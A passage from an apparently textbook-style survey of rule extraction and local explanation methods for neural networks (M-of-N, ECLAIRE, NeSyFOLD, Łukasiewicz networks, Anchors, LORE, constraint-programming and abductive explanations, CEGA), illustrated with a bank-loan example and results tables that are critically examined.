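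The 1991 paper illustrates the third step with a unit that has three links with weights near 6.1, four with weights near 1.1 and a threshold of 10.9. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is too little to switch the unit on, while two strong links alone add up to 12.2, which is enough. Since the weak links can't change the outcome, the method drops them and the rule becomes "2 of the 3 strong inputs". A fifth weak link would raise 10.5 to 11.6, which is above the threshold, so the method would have to keep the weak links.

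Where this arithmetic does not show whether a group is needed, the method runs the training cases through the network with each group switched off in turn. It then removes any group that is not needed for any training case. This step can remove a group that matters only for a rare kind of applicant if the training data include no such applicants.

For the last step, Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with a threshold of 10.0, four conditions weighted 5.1 and three others weighted 3.5. Three rules can replace the weights and threshold. The unit turns on if two of the first four conditions are true, if one of those four and two of the other three are true, or if all of the other three are true. If a unit needs more than five such rules, the method leaves the weights in place.

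Readable rules also need names for the hidden units. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from an expert's rules, so each hidden unit corresponded to a named term before training. The extracted rules can use those names as long as training has not changed what the units respond to. The method does not suit networks that start from random weights, because their hidden units have no names and their links may not fall into groups.

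Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA problems. On the promoter problem, which had 106 sequences, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than those from every other method in the comparison, including C4.5 and the search for combinations. On splice junctions, the boundaries of DNA stretches that cells discard when making proteins, C4.5, which doesn't use a network, did about as well as the extracted rules.

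For promoters, the search for combinations produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, even with limits on how many it could return. M-of-N extraction produced nine rules from a network of about 3,000 links trained on all the promoter data, although five of them still contain weights and thresholds. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky".

On the training sequences, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. The 99% figure must be slightly too high, because the rules matched only 98% of the network's correct answers. When the network was wrong, the rules matched it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. The promoter task has two classes, so rules that disagree with a wrong network must be right. The promoter rules therefore corrected most of the network's errors on these sequences, which in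 Zhou's terms makes them a better classifier but a worse description of the network.

The extracted rules were sometimes more accurate than the network on new sequences. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to reduced overfitting, since extraction removes many weak links that had adapted to quirks of the training data. The promoter rules were more accurate than the network in earlier tests, but not after they changed the training procedure to make the network overfit less.

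### Substitution through many layers

The hidden units in most deep networks have no names, so a rule such as "refuse if unit 12 is above 0.4" explains nothing until its condition is replaced with tests on the applicant's features. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) does this one layer at a time. It first learns a decision tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer's activations, where each condition compares one activation with a threshold. For each condition, it then learns another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds, and it continues until all the conditions test input features.

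Substituting these descriptions into one another can multiply the rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and the previous layer provides four alternative rules for each. Any alternative for one condition can combine with any alternative for the others, so one rule becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If each alternative also has three conditions, each of the 64 rules has nine. Going back one more layer, again with four alternatives per condition, turns each of them into $4^9 = 262{,}144$ rules, or almost 17 million in total. Many would be redundant or contradictory, but the growth is still exponential.

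González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (2017), changed the network instead, retraining it so that rules would be easier to extract. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, left the network alone and changed the substitution. Their method, ECLAIRE, replaces all the conditions of a rule at once:

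1. Run the training cases through the network and record every hidden layer's activations and the output class.
2. For each hidden layer separately, learn rules that predict the class from that layer's activations.
3. For each of these rules, mark the training cases that satisfy all its conditions together.
4. Learn rules that predict from the features which cases have the mark, and give them the original rule's class.

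If four rules on the features are enough to describe the marked cases, the rule with three conditions becomes four rules instead of 64. Each hidden layer adds its own rules to a common pool, so the number of rules does not multiply from layer to layer. A new case gets its class by majority vote among the rules it satisfies, or a default class if it satisfies none. When the rules are learned with C5.0, the successor to C4.5, the running time grows at most in proportion to $dN^3m$, where $d$ is the number of hidden layers, $N$ the number of training cases and $m$ the largest number of activations in a layer.

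Each layer's rules link its activation patterns directly to the input features. The pool of rules therefore shows which inputs go with which activation patterns, but not how one layer builds on another.

### What ECLAIRE gains by looking inside

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on six problems. In the artificial problem XOR, each case consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. Two problems use gene activity to predict subtypes of breast cancer, MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics, and the last is to recognise letters of the alphabet. The comparison includes DeepRED, updated to use C5.0, and a pedagogical baseline that runs C5.0 on the original inputs with the network's outputs as labels. These are averages over five splits of the data:

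| Problem | Fidelity, baseline (%) | Fidelity, DeepRED (%) | Fidelity, ECLAIRE (%) | Rules, baseline | Rules, DeepRED | Rules, ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0 | 88.1 | 91.4 | 1 | 9,150 | 87 |
| Breast cancer, cell markers | 93.0 | 92.3 | 94.7 | 22 | 4,141 | 48 |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 13 | 599 | 30 |
| MAGIC | 85.4 | 81.0 | 87.4 | 58 | 5,143 | 396 |
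| MiniBooNE | 94.1 | 86.4 | 94.6 | 151 | 263 | 1,485 |
| Letters | 60.3 | 4.1 | 55.7 | 468 | 16,203 | 1,219 |

The running times, in seconds on a 2016 laptop, were:

| Problem | Baseline | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.2 | 391 | 4 |
| Breast cancer, cell markers | 21 | 329 | 61 |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 17 | 523 | 54 |
| MAGIC | 3 | 708 | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 87 | 3,983 | 2,931 |
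| Letters | 5 | 2,849 | 473 |

On all six problems, ECLAIRE was faster than DeepRED and had higher fidelity, though its fidelity lead on tissue type was only 0.1 points. It also produced fewer rules on every problem except MiniBooNE, where most settings of DeepRED ran past the six-hour limit. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore had to prune DeepRED's trees heavily, and the small rule set matched the network poorly. On letters, the same pruning left DeepRED's fidelity close to the 3.8% expected from guessing among 26 classes.

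DeepRED's rule counts also varied widely. On XOR, the standard deviation across the five splits was about 16,000 rules, compared with 16 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that decision trees are sensitive to small changes in their training data and argue that DeepRED multiplies the resulting differences at every substitution.

ECLAIRE gained much less over the baseline that ignores the hidden layers. Its fidelity was between 0.1 and 2.0 points higher on four problems and 4.6 points lower on letters. On MiniBooNE, it gained half a point but used about ten times as many rules and took 34 times as long to run. The two methods' rule sets also differed in size, so some of the gain could come from having more rules. Arzamasov and colleagues addressed this problem by capping the size of their trees. Fidelity is also a weak test for tissue type, because 91.3% of the cases belong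 to one class and a single rule that always predicts that class would probably match the network about that often.

XOR is the exception, a case where access to the network's internals can matter. A decision tree chooses one test at a time, and neither of the two relevant numbers is informative without the other, so the baseline found no useful test and returned only a default class. The network had already combined the two numbers in its hidden layers, and ECLAIRE's trees could use that combination. Unlike DeepRED's rules, ECLAIRE's final rules rarely tested the eight irrelevant numbers. A better pedagogical method might still have narrowed the gap. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that trees need a large training set for this problem, and the baseline had only the existing inputs, whereas TREPAN would have generated more.

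The hidden layers can also lose information that simple rules need. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added the input features to ECLAIRE as another layer on the letters problem, its fidelity rose from 55.7% to 64.7%, higher than the baseline's. Using half of the training cases roughly halved the running time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by less than half a percentage point.

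Newer systems still use C5.0. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) runs it on data from a trained deep network and rewrites the resulting rules as a logic program, a set of statements that a reasoning program can execute.

### Conditions that test concepts

Even if an image network's rules could be rewritten perfectly in terms of its inputs, they would not help a reader, because the inputs are pixels. A rule such as "kitchen if pixel 3,041 is brighter than 0.6" is no easier to understand than a weight. Rules about images need conditions that test for something a person can name, and hidden layers may supply them.

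Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply small pattern detectors called filters at every position in the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews a family of methods that turn these filters into conditions for rules. One of them, NeSyFOLD, records a 1 for each filter that responds strongly to an image and a 0 for each that does not, so each image becomes a row of ones and zeros. The rule learner FOLD-SE-M then finds rules that predict a class from these rows, such as "kitchen if filter 14 is on and filter 52 is off". A related method, NeSyViT, produces rules for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them.

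Readers can't tell what a filter detects from its number, so NeSyFOLD also labels filters automatically. It compares the parts of images that activate a filter to regions that already have labels, such as "stove" or "bed", and picks the label that fits best. If filter 14 responds mostly to stoves and filter 52 to beds, the rule "kitchen if filter 14 is active and filter 52 is not" becomes "kitchen if there is a stove and no bed".

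A filter's label may describe only part of what the filter responds to. Sawant and Krejčí explain that networks often store more concepts than they have units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. If filter 14 responds to both stoves and piano keyboards, a correct rule about filter 14 becomes misleading when a name replaces the number. Rules over the internal features of language models have the same problem.

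Training a network for sparsity, so that few filters respond to any one image, makes the rule set smaller. Suppose twelve filters respond to kitchens in one network and three in a sparser one. The rule learner has twelve candidate conditions in the first, many partly redundant, and may need different combinations for different kitchens. It has only three in the second, so the rules use fewer conditions and a person has fewer labels to check. However, the extra training changes the network, so the shorter rules describe the retrained network rather than the original.

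People can also label units by hand when there are only a few. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) trains a network on three-by-three boards of handwritten digits, in which different digits stand for X, O and a blank square (B). After training, the researchers check which digits each of the network's three output units responds to. They name a unit X, O or B only if its responses are consistent, and then use those names to read the learned formulas.

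A list of which filters are on or off doesn't record where things are in an image. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) generated images of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in the right places or mixed up, and trained three networks to tell the two kinds apart with over 99% accuracy. Both kinds contain the same parts, so a rule can only separate them by using the parts' positions.

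Rabold and colleagues chose the concepts first and then looked for them in the hidden layers. For each concept, they trained a small linear detector on the activations at every position to map where the activations indicate an eye, a nose or a mouth. They reduced each map to the midpoint of its largest patch and worked out which parts lay above, below, left or right of others. The program Aleph then learned rules from face images that the network had classified as correct or mixed up. This method, inductive logic programming, can produce rules with variables, such as "the face is correct if it contains a nose A and a mouth B, and A is above B".

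Such a detector shows that a layer contains information about noses, but not that the network uses it. Sawant and Krejčí make the same criticism of linear detectors in general. The rules also cannot include anything outside the chosen list. If a network relied on the shading around a pasted-in nose, the rules would still be written in terms of positions, and they could still match most of the network's answers.

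### Networks that are formulas

The methods so far train a network first and look for a description afterwards. An alternative is to restrict the network during training so that each unit computes a logical operation. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with a logic in which statements can be partly true. Truth runs from 0 to 1, and the basic operations are simple arithmetic:

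$$\text{not } x = 1 - x \qquad x \text{ and } y = \max(0,\, x + y - 1) \qquad x \text{ or } y = \min(1,\, x + y)$$

If "high debt" is 0.7 true and "new job" is 0.6 true, "high debt and new job" is 0.3 true. With yes/no values, the operations are the usual "and", "or" and "not".

Leandro's units can do the same arithmetic. Each adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, a constant that acts as a negative threshold, and limits the result to the range 0 to 1. A unit with two inputs, both weighted 1, computes "and" if its bias is −1 and "or" if its bias is 0. More generally, a unit with $p$ inputs of weight 1 and $n$ inputs of weight −1 computes "and" if its bias is $1 - p$ and "or" if its bias is $n$, with the inputs of weight −1 negated. An input with weight 0 has no effect.

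If every unit meets this condition, the formula for the whole network gives the same output as the network for every possible input, so its fidelity is 1 and doesn't need to be tested. The formula is also faithful, because it repeats the network's computation step by step.

Some simple units fail the condition. The bank's 2-of-3 unit, with its weights changed to 1 and its bias to −1, still switches on exactly when at least two of its yes/no inputs are on. But the condition requires a unit with three positive inputs to have a bias of −2 for "and" or 0 for "or". Leandro uses a rewriting procedure that splits units that fail the condition into two-input units whose biases add up to the original one. Here it could produce "(A and B) or C" or "(A or B) and C", each of which agrees with the 2-of-3 unit on seven of the eight input combinations.

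The procedure keeps the candidate with the highest similarity score, $\lambda = e^{-\text{error}}$, where the error is the average difference in output. In this example, every candidate scores $e^{-1/8} \approx 0.88$. The formula "A and B, or A and C, or B and C" is exact for yes/no inputs, but splitting the unit can't produce it because each split uses every input only once.

### Getting the weights to settle

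Ordinary training produces weights such as 0.43, not −1, 0 or 1. Leandro uses the term "crystallization" for driving weights to whole numbers and compares three ways of doing it. The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a fast optimisation method, searches for a good fit but may not end close to whole numbers. Straight-through estimation rounds the weights every time the network computes an output, but keeps unrounded copies for training to adjust. The proximal method adds penalties to the loss that push weights towards −1, 0 and 1.

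For the Levenberg–Marquardt runs, Leandro added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that combines them always has two inputs with weight 1, so it computes "and" or "or" exactly if its bias settles at −1 or 0. This assumes that the layer's own output lies between 0 and 1, and the units inside the layer may still need rewriting. On heart disease, none of the ten runs settled without residual connections, while nine did with them.

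Leandro tested the three methods on six small datasets, with ten runs each. Three of the datasets, the MONK problems, are artificial and describe figures by features such as body shape and jacket colour.

| Dataset | Accuracy, Levenberg–Marquardt (%) | Accuracy, straight-through (%) | Accuracy, proximal (%) | Levenberg–Marquardt runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 66.8 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 6 of 10 |
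| Heart disease | 57.0 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 55.8 | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1 | 70.4 | 67.1 | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4 | 63.2 | 47.2 | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2 | 57.2 | 63.2 | 0 of 10 |

On breast cancer, the weights never settled on whole numbers under Levenberg–Marquardt, so there was no formula, and the table gives the accuracy of the network with unrounded weights. The other two methods produced whole-number weights in every run, but most of these networks still had to be rewritten because the biases must fit too. The proximal method also gave the same answer for every case on five of the six datasets.

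The accuracies are low. On heart disease, 37 of the 61 test patients were healthy, so answering "healthy" every time would score 60.7%, as high as the best of the three averages. Craven's trees reached 83.2% on a heart disease problem. Even known formulas were difficult to recover. When Leandro generated data from two short formulas, Levenberg–Marquardt found one exactly in one of ten runs and the other in five of ten.

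Leandro identifies only one formula from the real and MONK datasets as fully exact. The formula, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", comes from MONK-3 and classifies 97.2% of the test cases correctly. As printed, it doesn't name the shape or the colour, so a reader can't apply it. Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to noise in the data. However, the rule that defines MONK-3 includes figures with a green jacket and a sword, as well as those with neither an octagonal body nor a blue jacket. If the formula refers to octagonal bodies and blue jackets, it misses exactly 12 of the 432 possible figures, or 2.8%, and would therefore describe the network perfectly while leaving out part of the true rule.

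A formula for heart disease, from one proximal run, uses five of the 22 features. Its three active units all meet the condition for exactness, so Leandro's introduction lists it as exact, but the results describe only the MONK-3 formula as exact. The heart disease formula's reported accuracy of 85.0% is hard to reconcile with the table, where the ten proximal runs average 60.0% with a standard deviation of zero, which would mean that every run scored 60.0%.

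### Access, cost and exactness

All of these methods need more access than an interface that returns only classes. An inspector with a copy of the bank's network and a set of past applications could run ECLAIRE, which reads activations but doesn't change the network. M-of-N extraction would require a network whose hidden units had names from the start. Retraining the network to make it sparse or easier to extract rules from would require the bank's cooperation, and the inspector would need to check that the retrained network still classifies applicants the same way as the one in use.

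Even with full access, the inspector has to choose between exact rules and rules that take less computation to find. A complete search of input combinations would describe every on/off unit exactly, but it is feasible only for units with few inputs. ECLAIRE handles much larger networks by learning from samples of their behaviour, so its rules can be wrong about cases unlike those in the sample. Reading a formula from a Łukasiewicz network is quick and exact once every unit fits a formula, because the difficult work is done during training. This does not help an inspector who has to explain a network the bank has already trained. A bank that trains a Łukasiewicz network gets a new classifier, and Leandro's results suggest that it could be much less accurate than the old one.

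## How can a rule explain a single prediction?

A bank that turns down an applicant may have to explain only that one decision. A local rule is enough, but the applicant needs to know how reliable the rule is and who else it covers. Some methods accept a rule if the model's output stays the same for nearly all similar cases, while methods from formal logic allow no exceptions.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for conditions that hold a prediction in place, so that changes to the other features hardly ever alter it. An anchor $A$ for a case $x$ is a rule whose conditions all hold for $x$ and whose precision reaches a threshold $\tau$:

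$$\text{prec}(A) = P_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\,[f(z) = f(x)] \ge \tau$$

Here $D$ is a distribution of artificial cases, and $D(z \mid A)$ is the same distribution restricted to cases that satisfy the anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95. For tabular data, the method fixes the conditions in the anchor and samples the remaining values together from a single row of a validation dataset.

Calculating an anchor's precision exactly for a black box would take too much computation, so the method estimates it from samples. It accepts a rule if $P(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau) \ge 1 - \delta$. With $\tau$ at 0.95 and $\delta$ at 0.05, this means the precision must reach 95% with at least 95% confidence. Many rules may pass this test, and the method chooses the one that covers the largest share of cases from $D$, because a wider rule explains more decisions.

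The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time. Take an applicant with a missed payment, debt above 40% of income ("high debt") and under two years in the job ("new job"), for whom the bank's model returns "refuse". With invented counts, the first two rounds might look like this:

| Conditions held fixed | Artificial applicants | Output "refuse" | Estimated precision |
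|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 60 | 52 | 0.87 |
| High debt | 40 | 26 | 0.65 |
| New job | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 50 | 49 | 0.98 |
| Missed payment, new job | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

"Missed payment" scores highest in the first round but falls short of 0.95, so the second round extends it. The sample sizes differ because the method uses its queries where they help most. It treats choosing among the candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. At each step it draws one case for the rule with the best estimate and one for the other rule with the highest upper confidence bound. It stops when that upper bound exceeds the best rule's lower bound by no more than a tolerance, 0.1 in the experiments.

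An estimate of 0.98 from 50 cases is not yet enough. The method bases its confidence bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. In its simplest form, the lower bound is the smallest $q$ that satisfies

$$n\left[\hat{p}\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{q} + (1-\hat{p})\ln\frac{1-\hat{p}}{1-q}\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $\hat{p}$ the estimated precision. For 49 out of 50, the bound is 0.89, so the method keeps sampling. If the count reaches 294 out of 300, the estimate is still 0.98 but the bound rises just above 0.95. The bank can then give the applicant the anchor "missed payment and high debt, therefore refuse".

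This greedy search can miss a better anchor. Suppose "high debt and new job" also passes and covers 22% of artificial applicants, compared with 18% for "missed payment and high debt". The search never tests it, because it kept only "missed payment" after the first round. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates in each round and returns the passing rule with the highest coverage.

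Anchors were tested on three datasets (income, rearrest after prison and online loans) with three kinds of model, including a small neural network. Average precision on real test cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. Two of the nine averages could fall below 95% because the 95% guarantee applies to the artificial distribution, not to real cases. Coverage varied far more, from 1.1% for the network on rearrest to 28.6% for logistic regression on loans. For one model of the loan data, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor a prediction of "bad loan", while an anchor for "good loan" needed both a middling score and a loan of $5,400 to $10,000.

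In a study with 26 students, anchors also made people more cautious. After seeing one anchor on the income data, the students predicted the model's output in only 43% of cases, but all of those predictions were right. After one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that approximates the model near a case with a weighted sum of features, they made predictions in 89% of cases, and 68% of those were right. After a second explanation, their predictions were right about equally often, 87% of the time with anchors and 90% with LIME.

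Anchors become long when a case lies near the model's decision boundary. The income model gave one person a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of the twelve features. A rule this long correctly shows that almost any change would alter the output, but it applies to hardly anyone else. An anchor can also have exceptions that sampling rarely finds but that tests over the whole input space can expose.

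### What would have changed the outcome

An anchor gives a sufficient reason for a refusal, but the applicant may care more about how to get approved. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method that provides both kinds of explanation. LORE fits a small decision tree to the model's behaviour around one case. The branch containing the case gives the reason for the decision, and nearby branches show what changes would lead to a different one.

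LORE first has to generate the neighbourhood. It starts with copies of the case and changes them by simulated evolution for ten generations, swapping values between copies and replacing some with values from the data. Half of the search looks for neighbours with the same output, using the score

$$\text{fitness}(z) = [f(z) = f(x)] + (1 - d(x, z)) - [z = x]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. A neighbour at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if the model gives it the same output and 0.9 if not. An exact copy scores only 1, which pushes the search away from the original case. The other half reverses the first term and looks for close neighbours with a different output. Together they give the tree about 1,000 cases, balanced between the two outcomes and dense around the boundary it must learn.

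Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the next step with a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800 and whose loan application the model denies. The clerk's branch gives the rule "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900, therefore deny". Four other branches end in "grant":

| Branch ending in "grant" | Conditions the clerk fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Age 18 to 25, another kind of job | 1 |
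| Age above 25, another kind of job, income at most 1,500 | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE returns the branches with the fewest failed conditions, here the first two. The clerk could get the loan by earning more than 900 or by changing jobs. These rules are counterfactual because they describe a case that differs from the real one. Counting conditions is a crude measure of effort, since it treats a slightly higher income and a new occupation as equal changes. The method can also suggest a change nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

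Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about income, credit and criminal risk, using neural networks, random forests and support vector machines as the black boxes. The tree agreed with the black box on 96.2% of the cases it was explaining. In the other 3.8%, LORE explained an output that the black box had not given. Fidelity over the neighbourhood was 0.993, but this figure is inflated because it was measured on the same cases that trained the tree.

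The counterfactuals were much less reliable. When the researchers changed cases as the nearby branches suggested, the black box gave the output the tree predicted only 58.8% of the time. The other ways of generating neighbours did worse, at 34.9% to 50.1%. A likely reason for LORE's failures is that it changes each value only just enough to cross the tree's threshold, so a small error in the threshold can leave the case on the wrong side of the black box's real boundary.

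Random neighbourhoods also make explanations vary from run to run, so two credit applicants with the same record could receive different reasons. For a neural network on the German credit data, ten LORE explanations of the same case had an average feature overlap of 0.69, where 1 means identical sets of features. The average for anchors was 0.53.

### Choosing a few features with a solver

Anchors and LORE are heuristics, so a better rule of the same length may exist. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, look for the best one. They fix a maximum length $k$ and ask which $k$ or fewer of the case's feature values determine the output with the least error. The precision error of a set of features $S$ is

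$$\epsilon(S) = P\,[f(z) \ne f(x) \mid z_S = x_S]$$

This is the probability that the model gives a different output for a random case that shares those values. It equals 1 minus the precision of the corresponding anchor.

The best short rule is hard to find because features can be combined in so many ways. With 60 yes/no features, there are about 5.5 million sets of five. Testing features one by one can miss the best set, just as the baseline's decision tree missed the relevant pair in XOR. Finding the best short rule from samples is NP-hard even for a model with only yes/no outputs, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

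Koriche and colleagues use a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best values of many variables under stated restrictions and can discard whole groups of combinations at once. Each feature has a variable that is 1 if the rule uses it, and each sampled case has one that is 1 if the rule misclassifies it. The solver minimises the number of misclassified cases, with the rule limited to at most $k$ features.

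That number is not quite the precision error. The solver counts two kinds of mistake: cases that satisfy the conditions but get a different output, and cases that fail the conditions but get the same output anyway. Suppose the bank samples 1,000 applicants and the model returns "refuse" for 500 of them:

| Rule for "refuse" | Applicants covered | Covered but approved | Refused but not covered | Total mistakes | Precision error |
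|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 400 | 52 | 152 | 204 | 0.13 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 180 | 4 | 324 | 328 | 0.02 |

The solver picks the first rule, although the second is a far more precise explanation for this applicant. Counting the refusals a rule misses favors rules with higher coverage, but users cannot set a minimum precision, as they can with anchors.

The method comes with a guarantee about its samples. Let $L(r)$ be the probability that a rule $r$ misclassifies a random case. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the expected precision error is at most the smallest possible $L(r)$ plus $\varepsilon$, provided that the number of samples $m$ satisfies

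$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left[k \ln d + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right]$$

where $d$ is the number of features. For rules of up to five conditions over 60 features, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires 4,833 samples. With the 1,000 samples in the main experiment, the margin is about 0.22, which is larger than most of the errors the experiment found.

Koriche and colleagues stress that the bound holds on average, not for each applicant. Suppose a model refuses 1% of applicants, in a pattern that no short rule captures. For a refused applicant, a rule that almost never applies misclassifies only about 1% of cases, yet the model approves 99% of the few applicants the rule covers. The average precision error across all applicants would be about 2%, so the published bound appears too tight even as an average. The proof averages over cases with one rule fixed, but the method learns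 a new rule for each case.

The guarantee also assumes that the solver finds the best rule. Koriche and colleagues tested two versions on neural networks trained on 25 datasets, with a limit of 60 seconds per explanation. The full version, Cop, averaged about 60 seconds on 16 of them. When time runs out, the solver returns the best rule so far, and the proof no longer applies. A faster version, Sat, ignores the refusals a rule misses. These are some of the average precision errors for rules of up to five conditions:

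| Dataset | Cop | Sat | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Criminal risk (COMPAS) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Credit approval | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Census income | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Nomao | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Dermatology | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Cop had a lower error than anchors on all 25 datasets. Sat did on all but Nomao, although Koriche and colleagues claim that both versions had a lower error on every one. On the dermatology dataset, five conditions were too few for any of the methods.

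The anchors' errors are suspiciously high for a method that requires a precision of at least 95%. Koriche and colleagues report that some anchors had a different conclusion from the model's output for the case, which Ribeiro and colleagues' definition rules out. The test cases were also sampled uniformly over yes/no features, so one applicant could have an income that is both low and high. If the anchors came from realistic samples, as in the original method, they were tested on a different kind of case from those used to build them. The comparison is therefore better evidence that Cop finds good rules for uniform samples than that anchors are poor explanations.

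### Explanations without exceptions

An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that forces the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Formally, a set $S$ is sufficient for a case $x$ if

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S$$

and it is an abductive explanation if no feature can leave $S$ without breaking this condition. Its precision is exactly 1 under any distribution of cases. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use the name "minimal sufficient explanation".

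Minimal here doesn't mean the fewest features possible. Suppose the bank's model computes exactly "refuse if there is a missed payment, or if there is both high debt and a new job", and an applicant has all three. The deletion algorithm finds an explanation by freeing one feature at a time and fixing it again if the output could then change:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the output become "approve"? | Decision |
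|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | High debt, new job | No | Leave it free |
| High debt | New job | Yes, with no missed payment and low debt | Fix it again |
| New job | High debt | Yes, with no missed payment and a long-held job | Fix it again |

The result is "high debt and new job". Neither condition alone forces a refusal, so the explanation is minimal. If the algorithm frees the other two features before the missed payment, it returns only "missed payment". The order therefore affects the length of the explanation and the reason the applicant hears.

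Each row requires knowing whether the prediction stays the same for every completion of the free features. A program can list all the completions of three yes/no features, but 30 free features have over a billion. For neural networks, researchers use verifiers, programs that either prove that an output cannot change within a set of inputs or produce an input for which it does. Deletion calls the verifier once per feature, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels requires 784 calls, each of which can take exponential time.

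Current methods make the problem manageable by weakening the guarantee. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) lets the free pixels vary only slightly from their original values, by up to 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. Fixing the other pixels then guarantees the class only under these small changes, not for every possible completion of the image.

FAME also reduces the number of calls by freeing many features together. Testing each feature separately doesn't show that this is safe. In the bank example, either the missed payment or the high debt can safely be freed alone, but freeing both allows an approval. FAME instead calculates a bound on how much each feature could reduce the lead of the predicted class over its rivals. Suppose the lead is 10 points and three features could reduce it by at most 3, 4 and 5. Freeing the first two is safe because the lead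 cannot fall below 3. The bounds for all three add up to 12, so FAME keeps one fixed, even if freeing all three would never actually reduce the lead that much. It then calculates tighter bounds for the remaining features and tries again.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, which they regard as the best earlier method. They used images for which a disturbance of the permitted size might change the class. The last two columns add a final run of VERIX+, which removes any feature that FAME's cautious bounds kept unnecessarily:

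| Network | Features, VERIX+ | Seconds | Features, FAME | Seconds | Features, both | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 225 | 9 | 224 | 14 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 122 | 6 | 114 | 34 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 5 | 333 | 9 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 7 | 322 | 138 |

FAME alone was faster on all four networks. Its explanations were smaller on three, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. All of these explanations are too long to read as rules, since even the lowest average is 114 fixed pixels out of an image's 784. They are more useful for showing which pixels the guarantee depends on.

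ResNet-2B is the largest network for which Boumazouza and colleagues report results. It is a small residual network from a verification competition, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They believe their explanations of its predictions are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. Exact methods are too slow for this network, so the explanations are minimal only according to FAME's approximate bounds and may contain features that a stronger verifier could remove.

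### From single cases to the whole model

Explanations of enough single decisions could add up to a description of the model. Pedreschi (2018) calls this approach "local-first" in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*. The simplest version selects explanations without changing them. Ribeiro and colleagues choose anchors one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most remaining cases. For boosted trees on the rearrest data, a single random anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten chosen this way covered about half.

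CEGA, by Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, looks for patterns that recur across explanations. It works in three steps:

1. Explain many predictions with a local method such as anchors, and write each explanation as a set of items. The anchor from the bank example becomes {missed payment, high debt, refuse}.
2. Find combinations of items that often occur together, using Apriori, an algorithm originally for finding products that shoppers buy together.
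3. Keep the rules that lead from a class to its conditions, and remove a rule if a shorter version of it has higher confidence.

CEGA's characteristic rules reverse the conditions and the class, compared with the discriminative rules used elsewhere in this field. A discriminative rule, such as "if missed payment, then refuse", has confidence $P(\text{class} \mid \text{conditions})$. A characteristic rule, such as "if refuse, then missed payment", has confidence $P(\text{conditions} \mid \text{class})$. It describes what is typical of a class, which may not be enough to distinguish that class from another.

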